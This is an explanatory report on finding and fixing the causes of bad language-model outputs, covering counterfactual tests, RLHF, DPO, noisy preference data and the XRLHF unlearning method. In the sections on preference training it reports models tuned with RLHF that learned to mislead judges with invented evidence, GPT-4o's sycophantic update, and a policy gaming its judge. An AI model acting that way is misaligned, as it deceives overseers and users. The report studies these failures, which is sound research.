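# Causal correction in language models: finding why an output is bad and fixing the cause

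## What it means to correct the cause of a bad output

Causal correction is a way of improving a language model by finding what caused a bad output and changing that cause. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next piece of a word and picking one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then tune it, often by rewarding the kinds of response that people prefer. This tuning can make good responses more likely without anyone knowing why the bad ones occurred, whereas causal correction starts with a bad response and looks for its cause.

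Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, took the idea from daily life, where, they write, people commonly improve an unsatisfactory outcome by finding a cause of it and correcting the cause. They applied it to models that had already gone through preference tuning, tracing bad responses to particular items in the tuning data and then reducing the influence of those items. The cause may also lie elsewhere: in a faulty step of reasoning, in a skill that the model lacks, in one action out of the many that a software agent took on a task, or in the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. (The term "causal language model" has nothing to do with this; it means a model that predicts each next word from the words before it.)

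### A wrong answer about returns

One invented example illustrates all the distinctions that follow. An online shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14. A customer asks the shop's chatbot, which is built on a language model, how long she has to return a pair of shoes. The chatbot answers that she has 30 days.

This could have happened in at least three ways. The shop may have pasted its policies into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the customer's question, and never replaced the old version, so the model correctly copied an outdated figure. Or the document may be up to date, with a return period of 14 days, or 30 days for orders placed before 1 March, and the model may have made a mistake with the dates and treated the customer's May order as if she had placed it before March. Or the prompt may contain no returns policy, and the figure may come from the training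 data, which held years of copies of the shop's old web page.

Each of these faults needs its own repair, because fixing one doesn't fix the others. An old document needs to be replaced, while a model that gets the dates wrong needs training on dates. If the figure came from training data, the shop needs a model with newer data or a prompt that supplies the current rule.

Rewriting the answer fixes none of these causes. Suppose an employee sees the reply and changes "30" to "14" before it goes out. This customer gets the right answer, but the next one who asks will still be told 30 days. If the employee instead asks the assistant whether it is sure and it changes its reply, the correction lasts only for that conversation. Automating the rewrite can also add errors. A filter that changed every "30 days" to "14 days" would also change a correct answer saying that the shop takes 30 days to repair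 a broken zip.

### Noticing, diagnosing, changing

Causal correction has three steps, and they take different kinds of knowledge.

Noticing that an output is bad takes knowledge of the subject. Anyone who knows the current returns rule can spot a wrong answer about it without knowing how a language model works. But a grader who remembers the old rule will mark a correct 14-day answer as an error, and someone will then look for the cause of a fault that does not exist. This step can also be automated. Liu and colleagues had separate scoring models rate each response and counted those below a threshold as unsatisfactory.

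A diagnosis names the cause of the bad output. "The policy document in the prompt dates from last year" is a diagnosis because it identifies a particular thing and implies a prediction about what the assistant would answer if the document were different. "The assistant was wrong about returns" repeats the complaint, and "The assistant was careless" doesn't identify anything that someone could change. The diagnosis may come from a person, a second model, the model that made the error, or an algorithm that searches the training data. The source matters a good deal, because a model's account of its own error is more text from the same model that made the error.

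Changing the cause can fail even after a correct diagnosis. The shop might delete the outdated document without replacing it, and the model would then fall back on its training data and keep answering 30 days. Or the developers might train the assistant so heavily on 14-day examples that it starts to quote 14 days for repairs as well. Any check on a fix therefore has to include questions the assistant answered correctly before.

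A person can notice an error and fix it without diagnosing the cause. Adding "Returns: 14 days" in capital letters at the top of the prompt will probably stop the error, whichever of the three faults produced it. This may be enough for a single fact about a single shop. But if the error came from an outdated document that also contains an old delivery charge and an old warranty period, the added line won't correct those, which nobody has complained about yet.

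### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test checks a diagnosis by changing the supposed cause, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. This is easy for the outdated document: one replaces "30" with "14" in the document, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and asks the same model the same question.

One rerun is rarely enough, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose the assistant gets the same question 100 times with each document, and answers "30 days" in 95 runs with the old document but only 2 with the corrected one. That is strong evidence that the old document was causing the error. But if the assistant had answered "30 days" in only 60 of the 100 runs with the old document, a single right answer with the corrected one would mean very little, since two reruns in five would have been right without any change.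 The comparison needs a control, which is a run in which the tester changes nothing, or changes something other than the supposed cause.

How hard the test is depends on where the supposed cause lies.

| Supposed cause | What to change | What to hold fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated document in the prompt | The figure in the document | The question, the model and the rest of the prompt | Seconds |
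| Slip in reasoning | The faulty line in the model's written working, after which the model continues from there | Everything before that line | Seconds to minutes |
| Old training data | The old pages, which the developers remove before training the model again | All other data and the training procedure | Up to the full cost of training |

The test for a reasoning slip works only if the written working leads to the answer. If the model would have given 30 days whatever the working contained, correcting a line of it will change nothing, and the cause must lie elsewhere. Testing whether training data is the cause means retraining the model, which is expensive, so researchers often estimate which examples made it behave as it did. This is called training-data attribution.

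More than one cause can pass the test for the same output. In the case of the outdated document, correcting the document changes the answer. If the prompt also contains an instruction to answer only from the documents supplied, that instruction passes too, because without it the model might have found the right figure on the shop's website. The earlier tuning that made the model follow documents closely may also pass. The shop's habit of changing its rules without telling the person who maintains the prompt passes as well, because the error would not have occurred if someone had told him. The wrong answer depended on all of these causes together, so removing any one of them would have prevented it.

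The test does not rank these causes. The choice among them depends on which ones the shop can change, how much work each change takes, and how many other errors it would prevent. Correcting one figure in the document takes the least work. Linking the document to the database where the shop keeps its rules takes more, but it also keeps the document correct the next time the policy changes. Retraining the model to rely less on documents would pass the test too, but it would be a very bad idea because the assistant would then get many things wrong that it now gets right.

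A real cause can also fail the counterfactual test. Suppose the old document is in the prompt and the old web page was in the training data. The tester deletes the document, and the assistant still answers 30 days, now from training. The document still caused the original answer. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces a result that another would have produced in its absence. Replacing the figure in the document instead of deleting the document would have shown its influence. The test result therefore depends on what the tester puts in place of the supposed cause, and sometimes the output changes only when two causes change together.

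### Three grades of evidence for a diagnosis

Researchers who propose a method of causal correction have to show that its diagnoses are right. They can offer three levels of evidence, each stronger than the last.

The weakest evidence for a diagnosis is agreement with a human label. Employees of the shop read 100 wrong answers and write down a cause for each, and the researchers count how often the method gives the same cause. This takes little work and is often the only evidence available, but the employees have seen only the conversations and not the workings of the model, so their labels are also untested diagnoses. High agreement can also overstate how well the method finds causes. If 80 of the 100 errors are labeled "outdated document", a method that always gives that label scores 80% without using any information about the errors.

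It is better evidence for a diagnosis if the errors become rarer after researchers act on it. Suppose the method finds that a model has trouble with dates, the developers train the model on 500 worked problems about dates, and its error rate on questions about returns falls from 40% to 15%. The training helped, but maybe not because it was about dates. Any 500 carefully written examples might have made the model more careful in general. Similarly, an agent that gets a second attempt at a task will sometimes succeed just because it tried again.

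The strongest grade is a fix that works better than a control of the same size aimed at something else. The developers train a second copy of the model on 500 examples of equal quality that are unrelated to dates. If its errors fall from 40 to 17, the diagnosis contributed next to nothing. If they fall only to 36, most of the improvement came from aiming at dates. The control must match the fix in the number of examples, the amount of training, the length of the advice and the number of attempts, because any of these could help by itself. The control's target also matters. It is easier to outperform training on 500 random examples than on 500 examples about reading policy documents, which address the rival diagnosis a sensible sceptic would propose.

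Even this grade doesn't establish that the diagnosis found the only cause or the best one to change, since several causes can pass the counterfactual test. It does show that knowing the diagnosis was useful.

### Do people improve this way?

Liu and colleagues describe finding and correcting a cause as a common and effective human strategy, but their introduction cites no evidence for this. Psychologists have studied a similar process called counterfactual thinking, which involves thoughts that begin "if only I had". Epstude and Roese argue that such thoughts can prepare people to pursue a goal, and *The functional theory of counterfactual thinking* updates their account.

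Thinking about how an error could have been avoided can also mislead. In *If only I could stop generating counterfactual thoughts*, Petrocelli, Seta and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 57 students to respond to each wrong answer on a practice exam either with how they might have got it right or with whatever came to mind. The first group studied less, did not improve, and finished 0.92 standard deviations behind the second. The researchers suspect that counterfactual thoughts gave students a false sense of competence, so that a student who blamed haste, for example, saw no need to study. They also cite an anagram experiment by Roese in which counterfactual thoughts helped.

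Organised reviews have a better record. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples and found an improvement of about 25% (d = 0.67), or d = 0.58 on objective measures. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, found d = 0.79 across 61 studies. But many of the studies Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled lacked random assignment, and their definition of a debrief excludes solitary reflection. Debriefs also combine diagnosis with discussion and goal-setting, so the gain may not come from the diagnosis. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, found that soldiers who reviewed both successes and failures improved more than soldiers who reviewed only failures. The study had no group without a review because the army did not allow one.

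Hospitals can repeat a mistake when they investigate its cause poorly. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes an eye operation in which a patient received the wrong lens. Investigators blamed the presence of two lenses in the room and a failed double check, and the hospital made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, another patient there received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen. Peerally and colleagues write that investigators may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation cannot or will not change. The "5 whys" is a popular technique of repeatedly asking "why?", but Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, does not attribute its popularity to evidence that it works.

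### How preference tuning works

The usual alternative to causal correction uses preference pairs and requires no diagnosis. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. In the shop example, the prompt is the question about the shoes, the better response gives 14 days and the worse one gives 30. The pair records which response the person preferred, but not where the 30 came from.

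Two methods of learning from such pairs matter here. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF in three stages before presenting a simpler alternative. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, which produces the reference model. They then have the reference model write pairs of responses to many prompts, and people mark the better response in each pair.

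In the second stage the developers train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score r. People's choices are noisy, so the method treats them as a matter of probability. Write w for the response that the person preferred and l for the other. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, is then

P(w preferred to l) = sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance. If the 14-day answer scores one point more than the 30-day answer, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference counts, and adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under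 this formula.

The third stage tunes the language model itself. In this setting it goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule π that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The developers look for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and the average is over the prompts and the responses that the policy writes. KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero if the policy has not moved, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate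 only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The developers then let the policy write responses, score them, and gradually make the high-scoring ones more probable.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the 30-day answer with probability 0.9 and the 14-day answer with probability 0.1, and the 14-day answer scores one point more. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives the 14-day answer about 45% of the time. With β = 0.25, which reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model, it does so about 86% of the time. Whatever inclined the reference model towards 30 days still affects the result through the factor 0.9,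 which the reward has to outweigh.

The newer method, direct preference optimization or DPO, is Rafailov and colleagues' own. They noticed that one can turn the formula round and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What is left contains no reward model at all. The policy can learn from the preference pairs directly, by minimising the average over all pairs of the DPO loss:

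loss = −log sigmoid( β · log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)) )

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the 14-day answer and halves that of the 30-day answer, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, making larger changes for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output can degenerate. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), DPO did at least as well as RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and was much simpler to run.

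## How preference training treats a bad output

Preference training makes a bad response less likely without recording why the model wrote it. In the shop example, a person would label the pair the same way whether the 30 came from an old document, a mistake with dates or the training data.

The pair also doesn't record why the person chose one answer over the other. They may have preferred the 14-day answer because it was shorter, without noticing the figure. The preferred answer can also be bad. If the two answers gave 30 and 45 days, the person might choose 30 because it is closer to the truth, and training would then make a wrong answer more common.

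### What one pair does to the model

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter the opposite way. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the DPO loss:

gradient = −β · average of [ sigmoid(r̂_l − r̂_w) · (∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x)) ]

As before, w is the preferred response and l the other. The symbol r̂ stands for the reward implied by the policy's probabilities, β · log(π/π_ref), and ∇ means "the gradient of". The difference in the round brackets is the direction that makes w more probable and l less probable. The sigmoid in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much this pair contributes to the update.

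The weight depends on the margin, r̂_w − r̂_l. Before training, the margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If training raises the margin to 1 in favour of the 14-day answer, the weight falls to sigmoid(−1), or about 0.27. At a margin of 3, it would be about 0.05. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore have less effect as their margin grows.

Now suppose the annotator clicked the wrong button, so the pair lists the 30-day answer as preferred. With the same model, the margin for this pair is −1 and the weight is sigmoid(1), or 0.73. Training now wrongly makes the 30-day answer more probable and the 14-day answer less probable, and the push is about 2.7 times as strong as it would be for a correctly labelled copy of the pair. This is because the loss gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model's ranking contradicts the label, whether the model or the annotator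 is wrong.

The margin can also be positive when the wrong answer is still more likely than the right one, because it measures change from the reference model. If training raises the correct 14-day answer from 10% to 20% and cuts the wrong 30-day answer from 90% to 45%, the margin is positive, but the model still gives the wrong answer more than twice as often as the right one.

The update also applies to the whole response. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its words (or pieces of words), so the gradient pushes up the probability of every word in the preferred answer, including an opening apology that had nothing to do with the choice. If two responses begin with identical words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly, and the update takes effect only from the point where the responses diverge. Two answers that differ only in the figure therefore target the error much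 more precisely than two answers written independently, but even they show only where the error appears in the text, not what caused it.

### The argument for finding the cause

A comparison shows which response is better, but not why, and lowering the probability of a response can leave its cause in place. The fault can then return on other prompts, which is the argument for causal correction. For example, a chatbot that confuses dates might learn from the pair about shoes to answer "14 days", but still get the dates wrong when a customer asks whether her warranty has expired.

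Many comparisons together might show why people prefer one answer to another, though a single comparison can't. If people prefer the answer with the current figure whether it is long or short, polite or curt, their choices show that the figure matters. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) works out when this kind of inference is possible. It treats the two responses as a treatment and the person's choice as the outcome, as in a medical trial. Under certain assumptions, the choices then show what people would prefer in cases they haven't been shown. These assumptions include that no hidden trait of the judges affects both what they see and what they choose, and that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data.

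That last assumption is hard to satisfy because good qualities tend to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as it weakens. They took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preferences from a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on datasets with different degrees of correlation between the two qualities, and tested each model on new pairs like those it was trained on and on pairs with a negative correlation.

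| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy drops by almost five points even when the correlation is zero, so correlated training data doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap doubles as the correlation rises to 0.9, and this is almost impossible to detect from accuracy on similar pairs. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset, which is widely used, is 0.63.

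Comparisons also can't show why the model wrote a response, and I think more data wouldn't change this, because they are only evidence about why people prefer a response. A million pairs could establish that customers want the current return period, but not that the model got the old one from a document in its prompt.

A different objection to the premise that the cause can stay in place is that gradient updates already act on the cause. An update changes each parameter according to how much that parameter affects the probability of the two responses. If the 30-day answer came from a set of weights that handles dates badly, the update will change those weights without anyone having to know they exist. This is a good objection, and it explains why preference training often improves answers to prompts that no annotator saw.

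However, the same update also changes every other weight that affected the two responses, and many different changes can make one answer less probable. The model could get better at dates, or it could just learn to associate this shop with the number 14. Either change lowers the loss on this pair, so telling them apart requires other pairs on which they lead to different answers.

Preference training cannot fix the cause of a bad output when that cause lies outside the weights. Suppose the prompt contains an old policy document that says 30 days. The model copies this correctly, but the annotator knows the new rule and marks the 30-day answer as worse. Training on this pair teaches the model to contradict its documents. It would be better to replace the document and leave the model alone.

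Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a case in which training made errors harder to notice without removing most of them. They used RLHF to tune one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and paid people to judge the outputs before and after. Approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points with a general reward model and by 6.0 points with one built for the task. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points. The share of outputs that were correct barely changed in any of the three cases.

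The judges also became worse at spotting errors. With the reward model built for the task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. The tuned model had begun to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and its programs contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The judges had only three minutes to assess an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), and programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human judgment. More careful judges would presumably have approved fewer wrong answers. But hurried judgment is common in preference data, and the result is what one would expect if training changes whatever is easiest to change.

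The fault can therefore return on other prompts, but this reasoning does not establish how often it will. Training on a large and varied set of comparisons will sometimes correct the cause without anyone identifying it, and in those cases a diagnosis only adds work.

Acting on a wrong diagnosis can also do harm that training on a preference pair would not. If the shop's developers blame the old web pages when the real fault is how the model handles dates, they may retrain the model without those pages. The model then loses the other information in them, such as the rules for older orders, and still gets the dates wrong. A preference pair would at least have made the wrong answer less likely on that prompt, and the KL penalty would have limited the damage elsewhere. Developers therefore need to test a diagnosis before acting on it.

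Liu and colleagues describe their method as "a post-training of RLHF", to be applied after preference tuning rather than instead of it. Bad responses can remain after tuning because the preference data was incomplete or misleading, and Liu and colleagues study only the misleading data. A preference pair may be mislabeled through error, bias or sabotage. A correctly labeled pair can also mislead if it teaches something that is useful for one kind of prompt but harmful for another.

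### When the preferences are the cause

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) repeats an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is "noisy", which it credits to Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024). Some of this noise may be honest disagreement, since two people can prefer different summaries without either being mistaken.

Random noise at this level makes the model less sure of the right order, but the model keeps that order as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Across many similar pairs, the correct and flipped labels push in opposite directions, and the pushes balance at the margin m where sigmoid(−m) equals the share of flipped labels. With 20% flipped, m is about 1.4, and with 40% it is about 0.4. Errors that all lean the same way do more damage because they do not cancel. If annotators regularly choose the longer answer when they are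 tired, training will produce longer answers.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tried to find and remove the harmful pairs using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example raised or lowered a model's error on a separate set of examples. They trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, removed the 10% rated most harmful, and trained again. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5%. This was better than removing 10% at random, but not significantly better than training on all the data. To save computing power, they had left out the posts that the summaries described, so the reward model could not check a summary against its source. The experiment is too small to show that bad labels are harmless, but it gives little evidence that they are easy to find.

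Accurate labels can still produce a faulty reward model if irrelevant features correlate with quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite earlier work in which reward models learned to favour length or formatting. They also describe a subtler problem that arises because users often judge answers to their own prompts. Suppose doctors ask technical questions and prefer technical answers, while laypeople ask simple questions. A reward model trained on this data cannot reliably predict whether a layperson who asked a technical question would want a technical answer.

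Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models using a dataset in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, each on their own kind of prompt. Other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts. When the training data kept the original split, all three models scored just under 55% on the missing combinations, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the two kinds of prompt. They mainly recommend changing how people collect the data, by deliberately varying one feature at a time.

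The best-known failure of a preference signal occurred in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

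*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

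The checks before release missed the problem because they relied partly on the same kind of evidence. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found its behaviour "slightly off", but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' reaction. Thumbs-down feedback depends on users noticing a bad answer, and sycophancy makes them less likely to notice.

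This diagnosis is plausible but only partly tested. Restoring the old version is a counterfactual test of the whole update. It removes the new reward, the memory changes and the fresher data together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the update without the ratings and keep everything else the same. OpenAI reports no such run and calls its explanation an "early assessment". The change to the standing instructions was a quick repair of the behaviour that did not change the training.

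### Feedback in words

A comparison doesn't include a reason for the preference, so an obvious remedy is to ask for one. *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model explains that the "first quarter" moon gets its name because the lunar cycle is three quarters complete. The numerical feedback is 3 out of 5, a score that would fit many different faults. The written feedback identifies the specific error by stating that the cycle is one quarter complete, not three quarters.

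*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method for training a model on revised outputs. People wrote comments on 100 summaries by OpenAI's InstructGPT, and InstructGPT used each comment to write 20 revisions. For each summary, the researchers picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment, using a numerical measure of similarity. They then fine-tuned another model, GPT-3, on the chosen revisions.

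Judges preferred the resulting summaries to human ones 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. A control model trained on the original summaries instead of the revised ones reached 44%, and judges preferred the method's summaries to the control's 57% of the time. With only 100 test posts, these differences are small relative to the uncertainty. The comments clearly affected the revisions, which included points from them 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model revised without seeing the comments. But Scheurer and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the revisions made without comments, so part of the gain may come from revision itself rather than from the comments. The method also needed a large model. In a simpler task, removing particular words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.7%.

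Xu and colleagues used criticism of a response to find its faulty words. Their method, contrastive unlikelihood training, runs the model twice over the same flawed response, once with the real criticism in the prompt and once with false praise. Words that are much more probable after the criticism are probably the ones it is about. In one example, the criticism is "Not capitalized", and the response begins with a lower-case "a". The model gives that "a" a probability of 0.82 after the criticism and 0.03 after the praise, while the next word, "former", gets 0.94 both times. Training then makes the "a" less probable and teaches the model to imitate the remaining words as usual.

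Training this way on 1,317 criticisms raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from about 2% to 61%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Identifying the right words to penalise seems to have been essential, because training failed to converge when Xu and colleagues penalised every word of the flawed responses.

They also compared the method with DPO on the same prompts and responses. With 1,000 prompts, it beat DPO by 38 points on one base model and by 23 on another, but did slightly worse on two multiple-choice tests. They warn that a fair comparison is hard, and their own comparison favours the criticisms. The dataset's original comments mostly praised the responses and worked poorly, so they had GPT-4 write new ones to suit the method, while DPO used the dataset's original scores.

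Both methods identify what is wrong with the text. The criticism of the moon answer points out the false statement, which a preference pair does not do. But the criticism would be the same whether the model had learned a wrong fact or slipped while writing, so it does not identify a cause in the sense used in this report.

More recent work is mostly about turning written feedback into better training signals. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses no scores and instead trains the model to produce responses that fit a given piece of feedback, first on stored examples and then on new ones. A similar idea had done badly in experiments by Xu and colleagues, where training a Llama 2 chat model to reproduce flawed responses alongside their criticisms cut its win rate from 81% to 37%. They attribute the approach's weakness to its use of bad responses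 as examples to imitate.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares reward models that output only a score with generative ones, which write out an evaluation. The score-only models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Generative models improved substantially from 7 to 32 billion parameters, while the score-only models gained little even at 70 billion. The benefit of written reasons may therefore depend on the model being large enough to use them, as Scheurer and colleagues found with revisions.

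The most direct recent comparison comes from Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for a scarce human expert and wrote a detailed assessment and a score for each output it saw. A weaker model learned from these assessments and served as the regular judge during training. At fixed intervals, the expert assessed new outputs from the model being trained, and the judge learned from those assessments too.

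Ye and Benton compared their method with training directly on the expert's scores, which took up to roughly 100,000 assessments. For stories, their method achieved about 80% of the improvement from direct training with up to 20 times fewer assessments, and the full improvement with 3 times fewer. For experiment plans, it achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer. These savings come from the whole procedure, including the trained judge and the repeated updates, so they do not measure the value of the words alone.

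A control run on the stories comes closer to that. Ye and Benton trained the judge on the expert's scores without the written reasoning and found it "much less robust": the policy soon learned to write stories that the judge scored highly but the expert rated lower, and the judge's agreement with the expert fell quickly. Just putting written guidance in the judge's prompt was less effective. It achieved up to 35% of the possible improvement in both settings, well above the unassisted judge's 8% for stories but no better than its 39% for experiment plans.

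Even in the successful runs, the policy received only a number for each output. The written assessments made that number more accurate, but the update still spread across all the weights that had affected the output. A language model played the expert, so the savings may differ with human experts, whose comments are likely to be shorter and less consistent.

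## Tracing bad responses to preference data and unlearning it

A reward model is trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs, but its scores don't show which pairs shaped them. Liu and colleagues try to identify those pairs for one bad response at a time. Their method, XRLHF (explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback), selects the preference pairs that seem to have caused the response's high reward, reduces their influence on the reward model, and then tunes the policy again. An algorithm makes the diagnosis without asking the language model why it wrote the response.

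RLHF makes a policy more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly, so when the policy writes a bad response, Liu and colleagues infer that the reward model gave it a high score. The reward model learned its scores from preference pairs, so some of those pairs should account for the high score.

### From a bad response to a set of pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer on top. For each prompt and response, the network computes a long list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x, y). The extra layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

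r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here θ is the list of weights, or reward parameters. A preference pair contains two responses and therefore has two feature vectors. Liu and colleagues represent the pair by the difference between them:

Δ = φ(x, w) − φ(x, l)

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that people prefer w to l is sigmoid(θ · Δ), so training raises θ · Δ for each pair. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the differences Δ as points with high reward. A bad response whose feature vector lies near or between some of these points should have a high reward too.

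This suggests two ways of choosing the pairs. One is to take those nearest to the response, but if even the nearest are far away, their rewards may be quite different from the response's. The other is to find pairs whose weighted average equals the response's feature vector. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, averaging the pairs' rewards with the same weights gives exactly the response's reward. But many different sets of pairs may meet this condition.

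XRLHF combines the two ideas. It uses the convex hull of the differences, which is the set of all points that one can reach by averaging them with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For points on a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the point in the hull that is closest to the feature vector of the bad response. This is its projection, and it is the same as the original point if that already lies in the hull.
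2. Rank all the preference pairs by their distance from the projected point.
3. Add the nearest remaining pair to the set, and check whether some weighted average of the pairs in the set equals the projected point.
4. Stop if one does. Otherwise, repeat step 3.

Suppose feature vectors have only two numbers, the reward parameters are (2, 1), and there are three pairs, with differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). The bad response has the features (0.5, 0.5), which lie in the hull. The first two pairs are each about 0.71 away from it and the third is about 3.54 away. The algorithm first adds (1, 0), which cannot reproduce the response's features alone, and then (0, 1). With a weight of one half each, these two differences reproduce the features exactly, so the algorithm stops without adding (3, 3). The two differences have rewards of 2 and 1, and their average, 1.5, is also the reward of the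 response.

Searching every possible set of pairs would take too long because the number of sets doubles with each additional pair. Adding pairs one at a time avoids this, and Liu and colleagues prove that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of pairs. But this method can include pairs that contribute nothing to the explanation.

Suppose a fourth pair has the difference (0.6, 0.7). It is the closest to the target, so the algorithm adds it first. However, the target's two numbers add up to 1, the new pair's add up to 1.3, and every other pair's add up to at least 1, so any average that gives the new pair some weight will add up to more than 1. The algorithm then adds (1, 0) and (0, 1) and returns three pairs, with the new pair's weight at zero. This can happen whenever the projected point lies on the edge of the hull, as it always does when the response started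 outside the hull. The correction step ignores the weights and unlearns every pair in the set, including any with zero weight.

### Unlearning the pairs

Unlearning means changing a trained model to reduce the influence of chosen training examples. Liu and colleagues do it by running training in reverse. If L is the average log-probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choices in the selected pairs, normal training changes the parameters in the direction that raises L, and unlearning changes them in the direction that lowers it:

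θ_new = θ − α · ∇L

The learning rate α sets the size of each step. In the linear case, each pair contributes sigmoid(−θ · Δ) · Δ to the gradient. In the example with two selected pairs, one step with α = 1 changes the reward parameters from (2, 1) to about (1.94, 0.87). The reward of the bad response falls from 1.5 to 1.40. The reward of (3, 3), which the algorithm did not select, also falls from 9 to 8.42 because it depends on the same parameters.

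Reversed training also has no natural stopping point. The factor sigmoid(−θ · Δ) shrinks during normal training, but in reversed training it grows from 0.12 at a margin of 2 to 0.88 at a margin of −2, so the steps get larger. Once the margin is negative, the reward model ranks the two responses in the opposite order, as if someone had swapped the labels. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of steps or the learning rate, so it is unclear whether they weakened the effect of these pairs or reversed it.

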